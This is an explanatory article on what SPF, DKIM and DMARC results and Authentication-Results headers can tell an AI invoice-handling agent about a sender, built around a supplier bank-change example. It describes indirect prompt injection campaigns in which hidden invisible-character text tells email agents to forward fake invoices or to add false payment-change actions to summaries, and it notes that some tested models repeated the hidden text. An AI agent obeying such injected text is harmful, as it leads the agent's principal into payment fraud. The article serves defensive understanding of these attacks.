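# Can email and web provenance signals tell an AI agent whom to trust?

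## What is an agent deciding when it trusts a message?

An AI agent is a language model that reads content and acts through tools, which are programs that do jobs such as sending mail, searching a mailbox or paying a bill. It works for a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow. Much of what it reads comes from other people. Companies now connect agents to inboxes that anyone can write to, and some senders want the agent to do things its principal would not agree to.

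Email and the web already carry checkable evidence about where content came from, known as provenance signals. A mail server can test whether a message is authorized by the domain in its "From" line, a browser can check a website's certificate, and public records give the age of a domain name. Engineers designed most of these signals for mail filters, browsers and people, without agents in mind. Whether they can help an agent depends on what the agent needs to find out, and "can I trust this message?" combines several questions that have separate answers.

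### How text turns into action

A language model takes in one long sequence of tokens (roughly, fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. When an agent handles an email, the software around the model assembles that sequence from standing instructions from whoever runs the agent, the principal's request, a description of the available tools, and then the email. If the model's output has the form of a tool call, such as forwarding message 114 to a certain address, the software carries it out, adds the result to the sequence and runs the model again. This loop may run dozens of times in one task, and every web page or attachment the agent opens joins the same sequence.

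So the email and the principal's orders reach the model in the same form, as tokens. Developers label outside content with markers and train models to give priority to the principal's words. Both measures help, but the markers are tokens too, and the priority is a learned tendency that holds most of the time, whereas a security engineer would want a rule that always holds. Some models do spot commands hidden in the data they are summarising, but there is no guarantee that they will. *Prevent prompt injection in email agents*, a guide from Nylas, which sells email software to developers, therefore overstates the problem when it says that the model cannot tell the data from the hidden command.

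Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a product page from an email security firm, compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which people typed database commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the user's entry to the database separately, so that the database never reads the entry as a command. The language models in general use have no equivalent safeguard, and Sublime says that prompt injection cannot currently be fully prevented.

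The attack is indirect prompt injection, in which somebody places text in content that an agent will read, worded to make the agent act against its principal's wishes. It is called indirect because the attacker never converses with the agent. (Sublime instead uses "direct" for attacks on agents and "indirect" for attacks on email filters.) Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) gives the example of an email that instructs Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, to search the user's mailbox for confidential information and send it to an outsider.

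The user may have no chance of noticing. In a September post on invisible characters, Microsoft (2026) explained that computers store the Welsh flag emoji as a plain flag symbol followed by characters that never appear on screen and spell "gbwls". The same characters can spell a whole sentence, which a mail program won't display but a model that receives the raw text may well read.

### An invoice from a known supplier

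Suppose a company, the principal, has an agent that handles its invoices. Its finance manager has set the agent up to read the accounts mailbox, match each invoice to an order and schedule payment to the bank account on file. An email arrives, apparently from Northfield Paper, which has supplied the company for six years. The sender says Northfield has changed banks, asks the company to pay this month's $18,400 into a new account, and links to a web page containing a letter with the new details.

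Suppliers do change banks, and fraudsters can exploit this even when no AI reads the email. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* relays an account of the ordinary fraud from Australia's national cyber agency. Criminals impersonate a supplier or an executive, or break into the real email account, and then redirect payments or alter bank details. The agency notes that small businesses often approve such changes on trust and by email, without an independent check. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of over a million emails whose sender posed as the chief executives of the target companies and pressed their accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. The emails included a forged invoice and a forged email thread from the software company ServiceNow.

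Northfield's email address ends in its domain, northfieldpaper.example. (A real supplier's domain would have an ending such as .com; .example is for illustrations.) Somebody registers a domain, usually for a yearly fee, and then controls it and every email address and web page under it. Registration shows little more than that somebody paid. Changing one of the 15 letters in "northfieldpaper" gives 15 × 25 = 375 different names, and a stranger could register any of them under .com that wasn't already taken.

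The Domain Name System, or DNS, is the public directory that computers use to look up records for a domain name. A query for northfieldpaper.example might return 192.0.2.10, the numerical address of its web server, and the names of the machines that accept its mail. The holder of the domain controls these records, so checks on email senders rely on them.

### Four questions about one email

An agent deciding whether to trust a message has to judge who sent it. The display name proves nothing, because a sender can type anything there. The domain is more useful, and a pass under DMARC, a standard for authenticating email, is evidence that the message was authorized by northfieldpaper.example. It does not show which person wrote the message. A thief with the password of Northfield's bookkeeper can send mail that servers cannot distinguish from Northfield's own.

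Even if the bookkeeper did send the message, the agent must still decide whether it has been altered. An email can arrive intact with a PDF in which somebody changed the account number before the bookkeeper attached it. The linked page is not part of the message, so whoever runs it can change the bank details an hour after the email arrives. A sender can also invent the quoted thread at the bottom of an email, as the sender of the ServiceNow emails did.

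An email can arrive unaltered and still contain lies, so the agent also needs to know whether the sender is usually honest. This is credibility, meaning how likely a source's statements are to be true. Six years of correct invoices are good evidence of it, but only about the past, and attackers often exploit other people's good reputations. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported on a phishing email, analysed by the security firm Barracuda, that contained hidden instructions for AI assistants. It came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score. Loregian (2026), an engineer at the security firm Darktrace, tested an injection email with no malware, no malicious links and no warning signs in the sender's reputation. Both firms sell filters that promise to catch what reputation checks miss, so they have a reason to pick such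 cases. Even so, one email like the one Barracuda analysed is enough to show that a message can be malicious even when its apparent sender has a good reputation.

Even if the email is from Northfield, nobody has tampered with it, and Northfield is an honest firm that has in fact changed banks, the agent must still decide what authority the message has: whether it may have no effect, supply a fact, or cause an action. Northfield can credibly supply the fact that it has a new account, but that doesn't entitle it to change the company's payment records, because the company never gave its suppliers that power. A careful human clerk would believe the email and still ring the number on file before changing anything.

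A sender can also have authority without being a reliable source of facts. A finance manager who often misremembers dates can still order a payment, which even the most accurate encyclopaedia has no authority to do. Provenance signals are evidence of who sent a message and whether it is intact, and, when combined with the sender's history, of whether the sender is honest. Authority comes from the principal. If a principal decides that a verified supplier may do certain things, the signal only identifies the supplier as the holder of a permission that somebody had already chosen to grant.

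Neely (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)*, a response to the launch of a service that gives agents their own inboxes. Before a company puts an agent to work, Neely wants it to ask what can reach the agent and whose authority the agent acts with when it responds. The stakes depend on the agent's tools. Nylas advises developers to treat each tool as authority they give the model. If the agent can only draft replies, a user can delete an attacker's planted reply with one click, but nobody can recall a reply the agent has sent. Nylas estimates that 80 percent of useful email work doesn't require the power to send. That is a vendor's rule of thumb, but an invoice agent that can make payments clearly falls outside that 80 percent.

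### Hidden instructions in real invoices

Until the middle of 2026, attackers mostly aimed prompt injections at AI security tools rather than at agents. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, wrote for Sublime in June that almost all the injections they were seeing in real mail tried to trick these tools into passing a malicious email as harmless, so that it could then deceive a person in the usual way.

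On October 22 Sublime observed a campaign closer to the Northfield case, which it reported four days later in "Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents". Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes emails sent mostly to financial controllers. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target company, attached an invoice for about $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity firm, added a fake reply chain and offered an expiring 10% discount. Besides this material for the human reader, the emails contained a passage for any agent reading the same mailbox. It was set in white one-pixel type inside an element of zero height and width, and written in the same invisible characters used in the Welsh flag emoji. Decoded, it was an instruction to forward the email, with its PDF unchanged, to an address at the target's own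 company that began with "ap.confirm", apparently in the hope of reaching accounts payable.

The instruction is modest, but cleverer than an order to pay. Agents and people forward invoices all day. If an agent had obeyed, the next reader would have received the fake invoice from the controller's real mailbox, inside the company. That second email would have correctly passed an origin check, but the check would not have shown where the invoice started. Judging credibility would not have caught the hidden passage either, since "forward this email" is neither true nor false. The only useful question is whether a stranger's email should be allowed to make the agent forward things.

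Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never surfaced the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting it. These were tests, and Trent says injection aimed at inbox agents is in an experimental phase. Mascellino also reports a variant that Barracuda found, which is even closer to the Northfield email. A hidden block in an invoice email instructed the AI to add a false priority action to its summary, telling the reader to change a vendor's payment details. The agent needs no payment tool for this, because an employee who trusts the summary wires the money.

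For now, an invoice agent will meet many more plain lies than hidden commands. In late November, *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks* (Touil, 2026) reported that Microsoft's security product Defender had caught almost 10,000 attempts in four weeks. Microsoft says Defender now isolates such emails before delivery. The figure covers only attempts that the filter recognised, so it excludes those that got through and doesn't measure how many agents would have obeyed. It is also small compared with ordinary email fraud. In its review of the second quarter, Microsoft (2026) described one automated campaign of business email compromise, the kind of fraud that Australia's agency warns about, which reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Email phishing then rose sharply at the end of September, according to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape*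 (2026).

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Every provenance signal is imperfect, so it matters how common attacks are. The base rate is the share of incoming content that is hostile before anyone looks at a signal. If 20 of the 10,000 emails that reach the accounts mailbox in a year are hostile, the base rate is 0.2%. (These and the following numbers are invented for illustration.) The rate depends heavily on which emails one counts. If 40 of the 10,000 ask for a change of bank account and 10 of those are frauds, the base rate for such requests is 25%. An agent that judged Northfield's email by the mailbox-wide rate would greatly underestimate the risk of fraud.

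The likelihood ratio measures how much a signal should shift that starting point. It is the rate at which the signal appears in hostile content divided by the rate in honest content, so a warning sign found on 60% of hostile emails and 3% of honest ones has a ratio of 20. Across the whole mailbox, the sign would appear on 12 hostile emails and about 299 honest ones, so only one flagged email in 26 would be hostile despite the high ratio. Among the 40 requests to change an account, it would appear on six frauds and about one honest request, so there it is strong grounds for stopping a payment.

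An honest email that the agent treats as hostile is a false positive, and harmless content can cause one. Microsoft's first, naive rule for catching hidden instructions looked for the invisible characters used to write them, and it also matched the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. An honest supplier's email could have been treated as an attack because it had a Welsh flag in the signature.

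## What does a passing SPF, DKIM or DMARC check prove?

The company's mail server usually runs three checks on Northfield's email before the invoice agent reads it. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks whether the sending server is allowed to send mail for a particular domain. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a digital signature on the message. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) checks whether either of these passed for the domain in the visible "From" address. A forged email can pass both SPF and DKIM, so a pass means little until one knows which domain it applies to.

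### The two sender addresses

Mail servers hand messages to each other using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol, or SMTP, which dates from the 1980s. An email sent this way has two sender addresses. The sending server gives one of them, the envelope sender, in a command called MAIL FROM, and other servers use it to return mail they can't deliver. The other is on the "From" line of the message itself, and it is the one that mail programs display. Northfield's email might carry these two:

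```
MAIL FROM:<bounce@mail.northfieldpaper.example>

From: Northfield Paper <accounts@northfieldpaper.example>
To: invoices@company.example
Subject: New bank details
```

An email has two sender addresses, much as a paper letter has a return address on the envelope and a letterhead inside. SMTP doesn't require the two to match, or either of them to be true. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) explains that any machine that sends mail can put any domain in both.

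### SPF checks the machine

To use SPF, Northfield publishes a list of the machines that may send its mail. The list is a text record in the DNS, and here it has one entry:

```
mail.northfieldpaper.example.  TXT  "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.25 -all"
```

When a machine connects and gives its MAIL FROM address, the company's server takes the domain from that address, looks up the record and checks the machine's numerical address against the list. If the machine's address is 192.0.2.25, SPF passes. The "-all" at the end of the record means that every other machine fails. Kitterman notes that without such an ending (or a pointer to a record that has one), a receiver can't firmly conclude that a machine is unauthorized. SPF has seven possible results, including "softfail", which means the machine is probably unauthorized, and "none", which means the domain has no usable record.

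Kitterman recommends running the SPF check while the sending machine is still connected, because the receiving server then knows the machine's address for certain. Software that checks later has to get the address from headers that the sender may have faked, and Northfield may have changed its list of authorized addresses by then.

An SPF pass therefore shows that a machine had permission to use the domain in the envelope, which the reader never sees. A pass is also easy to get without forging a domain. Herr and Levine (2026) point out in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current DMARC standard, that a bad actor can publish an SPF record for their own domain and then pass.

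### DKIM checks the message

Northfield's server also signs each email. It holds a private key, which makes signatures, and Northfield publishes a matching public key, with which anybody can check a signature but nobody can make one. The signature travels in a header:

```
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; d=northfieldpaper.example;
  s=inv26; h=from:to:subject:date; bh=q9Zk...; b=Tm4x...
```

The server makes the DKIM signature in two stages. First, it computes a hash of the body, a short string that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the text, and puts it after "bh=" in the DKIM header. Then it hashes the headers listed after "h=" together with the DKIM header itself, leaving "b=" empty, signs that second hash with the private key and puts the result after "b=". Because the DKIM header contains the body hash, the signature protects both the body and the listed headers.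 The server can standardize the spacing before hashing so that a mail relay that adds an extra space doesn't invalidate the signature.

The company's server has to find the public key. It joins the "s=" value, called the selector, to the "d=" value, the signing domain, and looks up the resulting name in the DNS:

```
inv26._domainkey.northfieldpaper.example.  TXT  "v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=MIIB..."
```

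It then recomputes both hashes and checks the signature. Selectors let Northfield use several keys at once, perhaps one for its own server and another for a newsletter firm.

A valid DKIM signature is evidence that somebody with access to the private key for the "d=" domain signed the email, and that the body and the headers listed in the signature haven't changed since. *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* (Kucherawy, 2019) contrasts this with SPF, which confirms only the message's route. A DKIM signature stays with the message whichever machines relay it.

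Attachments are part of the body, so the DKIM signature would no longer match if somebody altered the account number in Northfield's PDF on its way to the company. The signature would still match if somebody changed the email before the server signed it, or changed the linked web page.

Any domain can sign any message with DKIM, because the "d=" domain doesn't have to match the one on the "From" line. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) note in *From Matrix to Metrics* that when an email is unsigned, the receiving server can't tell whether the sender doesn't use DKIM or an impostor wrote it.

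### DMARC checks that the domains match

DMARC starts from the address the reader sees. The server takes the domain on the "From" line, known as the Author Domain, and looks for a DMARC record under that name with "_dmarc" in front:

```
_dmarc.northfieldpaper.example.  TXT  "v=DMARC1; p=reject;
  rua=mailto:dmarc@northfieldpaper.example"
```

If there is a DMARC record, an email passes DMARC when either SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the Author Domain. This match is called alignment.

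Alignment can be relaxed or strict. In relaxed mode, the two domains need only share an Organizational Domain, which is the highest name in the hierarchy that the same organisation controls. Here SPF verified mail.northfieldpaper.example, which is aligned with the Author Domain because northfieldpaper.example is the Organizational Domain of both. In strict mode, the two names must be identical. If Northfield had added "aspf=s" to its record to require strict SPF alignment, the SPF result would no longer count, but the email would still pass because the DKIM domain exactly matches the Author Domain, northfieldpaper.example.

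Relaxed alignment is the default, and Herr and Levine write that nearly all domain owners find it sufficient. But it makes the whole domain only as secure as its least secure subdomain. Someone who gained control of the DNS records for an abandoned promo.northfieldpaper.example could send mail as northfieldpaper.example and pass DMARC.

Now suppose a fraudster registers quickpost.example, lists their own machine in its SPF record, publishes a DKIM key and sends the company this:

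```
quickpost.example.  TXT  "v=spf1 ip4:198.51.100.7 -all"

MAIL FROM:<send@quickpost.example>     (from machine 198.51.100.7)

DKIM-Signature: v=1; d=quickpost.example; s=k1; ...
From: Northfield Paper <accounts@northfieldpaper.example>
```

A mail program would show the same sender for this email as for the real one. The checks come out as follows:

| | Northfield's email | The forged email |
|---|---|---|
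| Author Domain | northfieldpaper.example | northfieldpaper.example |
| SPF | pass, for mail.northfieldpaper.example | pass, for quickpost.example |
| DKIM | pass, for northfieldpaper.example | pass, for quickpost.example |
| Aligned with the Author Domain? | yes, both | no, neither |
| DMARC | pass | fail |

Both passes on the forged email are correct. The fraudster's machine may indeed send for quickpost.example, and quickpost.example did sign the message. An agent that received only the words "SPF pass, DKIM pass" would have the same evidence for the forgery as for the real invoice. (An invoicing service that Northfield had hired and set up carelessly could produce the same pattern, so a DMARC failure doesn't prove fraud.)

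### The 2026 standard

Internet engineers publish their standards in numbered documents called RFCs. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the main body for such standards, published the one Herr and Levine edited, RFC 9989, in May 2026. It replaces RFC 7489 of 2015, which was an independent submission with "informational" status and not the product of any IETF group, even though mail providers around the world built on it. RFC 9989 is on the IETF's standards track and represents its consensus.

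The test for a pass is essentially the same as before, but servers now work out the Organizational Domain differently. This is difficult because the DNS doesn't mark where one organisation ends and another begins. A person can see that mail.northfieldpaper.example belongs with northfieldpaper.example, and that two firms with names under .co.uk are unrelated, but the DNS doesn't record that difference.

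Under RFC 7489, servers relied on a public suffix list, a catalogue of endings such as .com and .co.uk under which unrelated people can register names. But the document didn't require any particular list or give guidance on how often to refresh it, so two servers could reach different answers about the same email. RFC 9989 replaces the list with a procedure called the DNS tree walk. To place mail.northfieldpaper.example, a server looks for DMARC records at three names in turn:

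```
_dmarc.mail.northfieldpaper.example
_dmarc.northfieldpaper.example
_dmarc.example
```

The shortest name that has a record is normally the Organizational Domain. If the operator of an ending such as .co.uk publishes its own record, it must label it "psd=y", which tells servers that the Organizational Domain is one level below. An organisation can also use "psd=n" to declare one of its own names the Organizational Domain. The walk is limited to eight queries so that an attacker can't keep the receiver's server busy by sending mail from names with hundreds of parts.

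During the changeover, a server that follows the old document and one that follows the new may disagree about alignment. According to Herr and Levine, a domain owner can avoid the problem by using strict alignment and publishing a record for every domain that appears on a "From" line.

RFC 9989 also removes the "pct" tag, which let owners roll out a policy gradually by requesting that receivers apply it to only a percentage of failing messages, such as 20%. Receivers usually got the sampling wrong, except at 0 and 100. Länge and colleagues add that an attacker facing a policy that covers half of all failures can send more emails to compensate. The replacement is a test flag, "t=y", with which owners request that receivers treat failures one level less strictly than the stated policy.

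### What a pass leaves open

According to Herr and Levine, a pass shows only that the owner of the Author Domain authorized the use of that domain in the message. It carries no "explicit or implicit value assertion" about the message or the owner, and a receiver may still reject the email.

A verified domain is still useful. Herr and Levine give reputation as an example, since a receiver that can reliably attribute mail to a domain can judge the domain by that mail. The invoice agent can more simply compare the verified domain with the one in the company's supplier file. It learns almost nothing from a DMARC pass alone, because anyone with a domain can get one. But if the pass is for northfieldpaper.example and that is the domain on file, the agent can tie the email to the domain the company has dealt with for six years.

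Much of what makes invoice fraud work is outside DMARC's scope, according to the standard itself, including lookalike domains and display names. A fraudster who registers northfieldpapers.example, with an extra "s", can publish the right records and pass. The pass is accurate because the fraudster owns that domain. Similarly, an email with the display name "Northfield Paper" and the address jk4471@freemail.example passes if freemail.example authorized it. People fall for this because many mail programs show the name prominently and the address barely or not at all, but an agent's software can ignore the name and read the domain.

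DMARC doesn't analyse content either. The account number, the PDF and any sentence written in invisible characters have no effect on the result, so an email can contain an indirect prompt injection and still pass.

DMARC can't identify anything more specific than a domain. The checks do not validate the part of an address before the @ sign, so a pass doesn't distinguish accounts@northfieldpaper.example from the chief executive's address or an invented one at the same domain. Many mail services stop their users from sending under each other's addresses, but the receiver can't verify that a service enforces this. This may be tolerable for a small firm's domain, but for a webmail domain, a pass only narrows the sender down to one of millions of users.

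DMARC also evaluates only the "From" header. A "Reply-To" header can direct replies to a different address, and a DMARC pass isn't evidence about that address. If the agent writes back to ask whether the new bank details are correct, it should write to the address on file.

All of this depends on accurate DNS responses. Herr and Levine warn that an attacker who can forge them can make unaligned mail look aligned. Defences exist, such as signed DNS records, and the attack takes far more skill than registering a lookalike domain.

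### None, quarantine and reject

A domain's owner uses the "p=" tag in a DMARC record to ask receivers to handle failing mail in a certain way. With "none", the owner expresses no preference. With "quarantine", the owner considers such mail suspicious, and receivers typically put it in the spam folder. With "reject", the owner considers every failure a clear sign that the use of the domain is invalid, and asks receivers to refuse the message.

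DMARC policies are requests. RFC 9989 forbids receivers to reject a message solely because the policy is "reject", since forwarding and mailing lists cause legitimate mail to fail. A receiver with no other information must treat the message as if the policy were "quarantine", but many receivers reject it anyway.

An email that passes DMARC under "p=none" is as well authenticated as one that passes under "p=reject", because the policy only affects how receivers handle mail that fails. If Northfield's record had "p=none", the fraudster's email would fail DMARC but could still land in the accounts mailbox, because under that policy the receiver must not treat an email differently for failing.

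Several people counted in 2026 how many domains have an enforcing DMARC policy, meaning quarantine or reject, and their answers differ mainly because they counted different domains. Many start from Tranco, a ranking of popular domains made for researchers. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (2026) uses its top million, and DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers the full list of 5.5 million. Länge and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, scanned the top 100,000 every day from April to December 2025. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* (2026) reports a one-day scan of the top 100,000 web domains by the company Palisade. EasyDMARC (2026) analysed 1.8 million leading domains. Valimail (2026) counted the top domains in twelve industries, which Spam Resource's *The state of DMARC in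 2026* (2026) lists.

| Who counted | Which domains | When | Have a DMARC record | Enforce a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valimail | top domains in 12 industries | published February 2026 | 78% | 42% |
| Chenard | 99,300 of the top 100,000 | August 2026 | 58% | 37% |
| Länge and colleagues | top 100,000 | April 2025 | 56% | 26% |
| EasyDMARC | top 1.8 million | published March 2026 | 52% | 23% |
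| Berezin | top million | July 2026 | 46% | 22% |
| DMARCguard | 5.5 million | February 2026 | 30% | 13% |

Both percentages are shares of all the domains counted. Some sources give enforcement as a share of only the domains that have a record, which raises Chenard's 37% to 64%. Palisade, EasyDMARC, Valimail and DMARCguard sell help with DMARC and benefit from worrying numbers, but DNS records are public and anybody can repeat the count.

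Länge and colleagues report a lower enforcement figure than Chenard for a list of the same length, partly because they counted more than a year earlier and partly because they defined enforcement more strictly. They treated a domain as unprotected if its subdomain policy was "none", since a fraudster could then send email from an invented subdomain such as support.northfieldpaper.example.

Well-known domains generally do better. Chenard (2026), in *The State of DMARC 2026*, writes that enforcement "collapses" further down the ranking. A regional paper supplier is unlikely to be near the top of any list, so the most useful comparison may be a small study. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined 129 organisations in March 2026 and found that 29% had no DMARC record and another 31% had "p=none". The remaining 40% had an enforcing policy, a higher share than in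 the top million. One likely reason is that working organisations send email, while many domains in a ranking of popular names hardly use it. Chenard's figures fit this explanation. After adjustment for rank, 89% of domains that receive their mail through Microsoft 365 had a record, and 68% of those enforced a policy.

Domains that have a DMARC record often seem to have published it only to meet a requirement. Google and Yahoo began to require DMARC from bulk senders in 2024, and Microsoft followed in 2025, but all three accept "p=none". The most common record in Berezin's data is "v=DMARC1; p=none;", which 58,064 domains publish in exactly that form. It doesn't include an address for the reports that would show the owner who is misusing the domain. It isn't clear that enforcement is becoming more common. Valimail saw it rise from 35% to 42% during 2025, while Berezin saw it fall by 0.44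 percentage points, as a share of domains with a record, in the thirty days to July 2026.

Domains with no DMARC record cause an agent more trouble than domains with a weak policy. Without a record, an email gets no DMARC result, even if it has a valid DKIM signature from the right domain. The agent's software could still compare the domains itself, but it might get the Organizational Domain wrong. A company can check its own suppliers' policies with one DNS query per supplier instead of relying on averages.

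### How the agent learns the result

The agent does not normally run these checks. The company's mail provider runs them on arrival and writes the outcome at the top of the message, in a header called Authentication-Results. If the provider's server calls itself mx.mailhost.example, Northfield's email would get something like this:

```
Authentication-Results: mx.mailhost.example;
  spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=mail.northfieldpaper.example;
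  dkim=pass header.d=northfieldpaper.example;
  dmarc=pass header.from=northfieldpaper.example
```

The opening name identifies who did the checking, and each result comes with the domain it concerns. Besides "pass" and "fail", a DMARC check can return "temperror" or "permerror" if it could not finish, or "none" if the Author Domain has no DMARC record. The result "none" is easy to confuse with the policy "p=none", but a domain with that policy does have a record, so its mail can pass or fail.

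The weakness of this header is that it is ordinary text, usually with no signature of its own. A fraudster can type one into a message before sending it. The forged email might arrive at the agent with two:

```
Authentication-Results: mx.mailhost.example;
  dmarc=fail header.from=northfieldpaper.example
Authentication-Results: mx.northfieldpaper.example;
  dmarc=pass header.from=northfieldpaper.example
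```

The provider wrote the upper header and the fraudster wrote the lower one. Kucherawy warns that the presence of the header doesn't make its contents valid. The reader must have grounds to trust whoever added it. Kucherawy draws a "trust boundary" around the systems that can be trusted in this way, which are those under the authority of the organisation that receives the mail. When a message crosses the boundary from outside, the provider has to delete any Authentication-Results header that claims to come from the provider itself, so any that still carries the provider's name must have been added inside. The provider needn't delete headers that carry other names, so the fraudster's header may survive, and the agent must disregard it.

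Somebody has to configure the agent's software with the exact name its provider uses in the header, and confirm that the provider strips forged copies. Kucherawy intended the header for programs to read, and this is safer for agents too. Ordinary code can find the provider's header, extract the result and the domain, and discard the rest. If the software instead passes the raw email to the language model, the model receives the provider's header and any forged copy as tokens, along with any sentence in the body that claims the message has passed DMARC. If a tool gives the agent only the subject and body of each email, the agent has no authentication result to check.

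The agent's software can recheck a DKIM signature itself if it has the complete original message and Northfield still publishes the key. To recheck SPF, it would have to trust the provider's record of the sending machine's connection, because it did not receive that connection itself.

If the finance manager forwards Northfield's email to the agent as an attachment, the attached copy may still contain its old Authentication-Results header. Kucherawy advises ignoring that header because the message has left the trust boundary and come back, and anybody could have edited it in between. The result on the outer email is reliable, but it applies to the manager's domain, not the origin of the invoice.

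## How can forged mail pass and honest mail fail?

A DMARC pass is good evidence about a sender only if strangers can't send mail through the machines on the domain owner's SPF list or resend mail the owner has signed. A failure is good evidence of forgery only if honest mail arrives directly and unedited from domains with correct records. None of these conditions always holds.

### SPF records that let strangers in

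A server that checks SPF assumes that the domain's owner trusts every machine on the list. Many owners list far more machines than they use. Suppose Northfield moved its mail to a cheap hosting company, didn't know which of the host's machines would send it, and listed the host's whole range:

```
northfieldpaper.example.  TXT  "v=spf1 ip4:198.18.0.0/15 -all"
```

An IPv4 address is 32 bits long. The "/15" fixes the first 15 bits and leaves 17 free, so the record authorizes 2^17 = 131,072 addresses. If the host lets its customers send mail under any domain, each of them can send as northfieldpaper.example. Their mail would pass SPF for the Author Domain, so it would also pass DMARC.

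In 2023 Czybik and colleagues scanned 12.8 million domains and found that 34.7% allowed mail from more than 100,000 addresses. To test whether outsiders could exploit this, they rented space on cheap shared servers and, according to emailexpert's *Unmasking Lazy Gatekeepers*, could send forged emails in the name of 26,095 domains, including those of financial firms, healthcare providers, lobbyists and political parties.

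Those figures are three years old, and a long list isn't dangerous in itself. Microsoft 365 sends mail for many companies from the same machines, which is safe as long as Microsoft stops each customer from using the others' domains. Relying on shared machines is still very common. When DMARCguard scanned 5.5 million domains in March 2026, 56% had a valid SPF record, and Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace together appeared in a third of those records. A domain owner who includes a service like this in an SPF record also authorizes every address the service adds later.

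If a neighbour on Northfield's host forged an email, the agent's software would find these results:

```
spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=northfieldpaper.example;
dkim=none;
dmarc=pass header.from=northfieldpaper.example
```

The only clue is the missing DKIM signature. If Northfield has signed all its mail for six years, software that keeps track of this could flag an email that passes on SPF alone. Herr and Levine suggest that domain owners put a "?" in front of risky entries in their SPF records. This changes the result from a pass to "neutral", so mail from those machines needs a DKIM signature to pass DMARC. The group behind the DMARC standard also debated dropping SPF from it, but couldn't agree.

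### Replayed signatures

A DKIM signature covers the body and some of the headers, but not the envelope, so it doesn't fix who is supposed to receive the message. Anyone who gets a signed email can send an exact copy to somebody else, and the signature will still be valid. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), a proposed successor to DKIM, explains that this appeals to attackers because it gets around any limit a mail service sets on how many messages each customer can send. An attacker who gets the service to sign one message can send out any number of copies.

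Attackers did this to Google in April 2025. The Hacker News' *Phishers Exploit Google Sites and DKIM Replay* (2025) relays the account of Nick Johnson, a software developer who publicized the attack. Victims received a notice from Google's no-reply address about a subpoena for the contents of their accounts. The attackers had inserted their own text into an automatic security alert, which Google's servers signed and sent to an account the attackers controlled. The attackers then had the alert forwarded to the victims.

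Gmail displayed the message without a warning, in the same conversation as genuine security alerts. It listed the email as signed by accounts.google.com and mailed by an unrelated forwarding domain. The chief executive of EasyDMARC said that SPF, DKIM and DMARC all passed. Only the DKIM pass could have matched the domain in the From address, because the machine that delivered the email belonged to the forwarding service, but DMARC requires only one matching pass. The link also looked legitimate because it led to sites.google.com, where any user can publish a page.

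Google said it had closed this route. The fix stops people from putting their own text into those alerts, but it doesn't change DKIM, so replay still works wherever an attacker can get a useful message signed. The case also shows that a signed email can contain text that the holder of the verified domain didn't write, so an agent that treated the whole alert as Google's words would have attributed the attacker's text to Google.

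The agent's software can look for clues in the "To" and "Date" headers. Northfield's signature covers both, so a fraudster who resends an invoice that Northfield wrote to another customer can't change the address or the date on it. But forwarded mail and blind copies also arrive without the final recipient on the "To" line, so a mismatch is a reason to ask, not proof of fraud. The Google attacker made the mismatch harder to notice by using an account named "me", the word that Gmail shows in place of a user's own address. Software that reads the full address would still detect it.

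### Gateways and checks without consequences

Many companies send their incoming mail through an outside filtering service before it reaches their mailbox provider. They do this by listing the filter in their MX record, the DNS entry that names the machines that accept a domain's mail. The provider then receives every email from the filter's machines, which aren't on any supplier's SPF list. Unless somebody configures the provider to check the machine that sent the email to the filter, the SPF check will fail for both honest and forged mail.

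Cloudflare (2026), which sells email security, lists this among the year's main threats. In its account, mail servers don't verify the sender again after a message has gone through a third-party gateway, and so treat forged mail from outside as internal or safe. The evidence in Microsoft's *Phishing actors exploit complex routing and misconfigurations to spoof domains* (2026) is slightly different. There the checks ran and failed, but the failure had no effect. With the target's domain changed to company.example, one of the published results amounts to this:

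```
spf=fail smtp.mailfrom=company.example;
dkim=none;
dmarc=fail action=none header.from=company.example;
compauth=none reason=905
```

"Compauth" is Microsoft's combined verdict, and reason 905 means the server did not act on the failure because the mail took a complex route. Microsoft has seen more of these attacks since May 2025. They don't work against companies whose MX records point directly at Office 365.

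Most of the attackers wanted passwords, but some sent invoices. One email had the address of the target's accounts department on both the "From" and "To" lines, with the chief executive's real name as the display name. It included an invented thread in which the chief executive appeared to discuss the bill. The attachments were an invoice for $9,860, a tax form and a fake bank letter confirming the account details. Because such letters can be faked, the one behind Northfield's link shouldn't reassure the agent much.

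This failure is especially dangerous for agents because the forged address belongs to the principal's own company, and an agent that takes no orders from suppliers may well take them from the finance manager. Microsoft's servers add a header to each email to show whether the sender is internal, and on these forgeries it was set to "True". Another header correctly marked the same emails as incoming. An agent's software should therefore ignore the "internal" label and require a DMARC pass for the company's own domain before it treats an email as coming from a colleague. Some honest mail will fail this test, such as messages from a payroll firm that writes in the company's name, and Microsoft notes that an internal sender on an incoming message isn't necessarily malicious.

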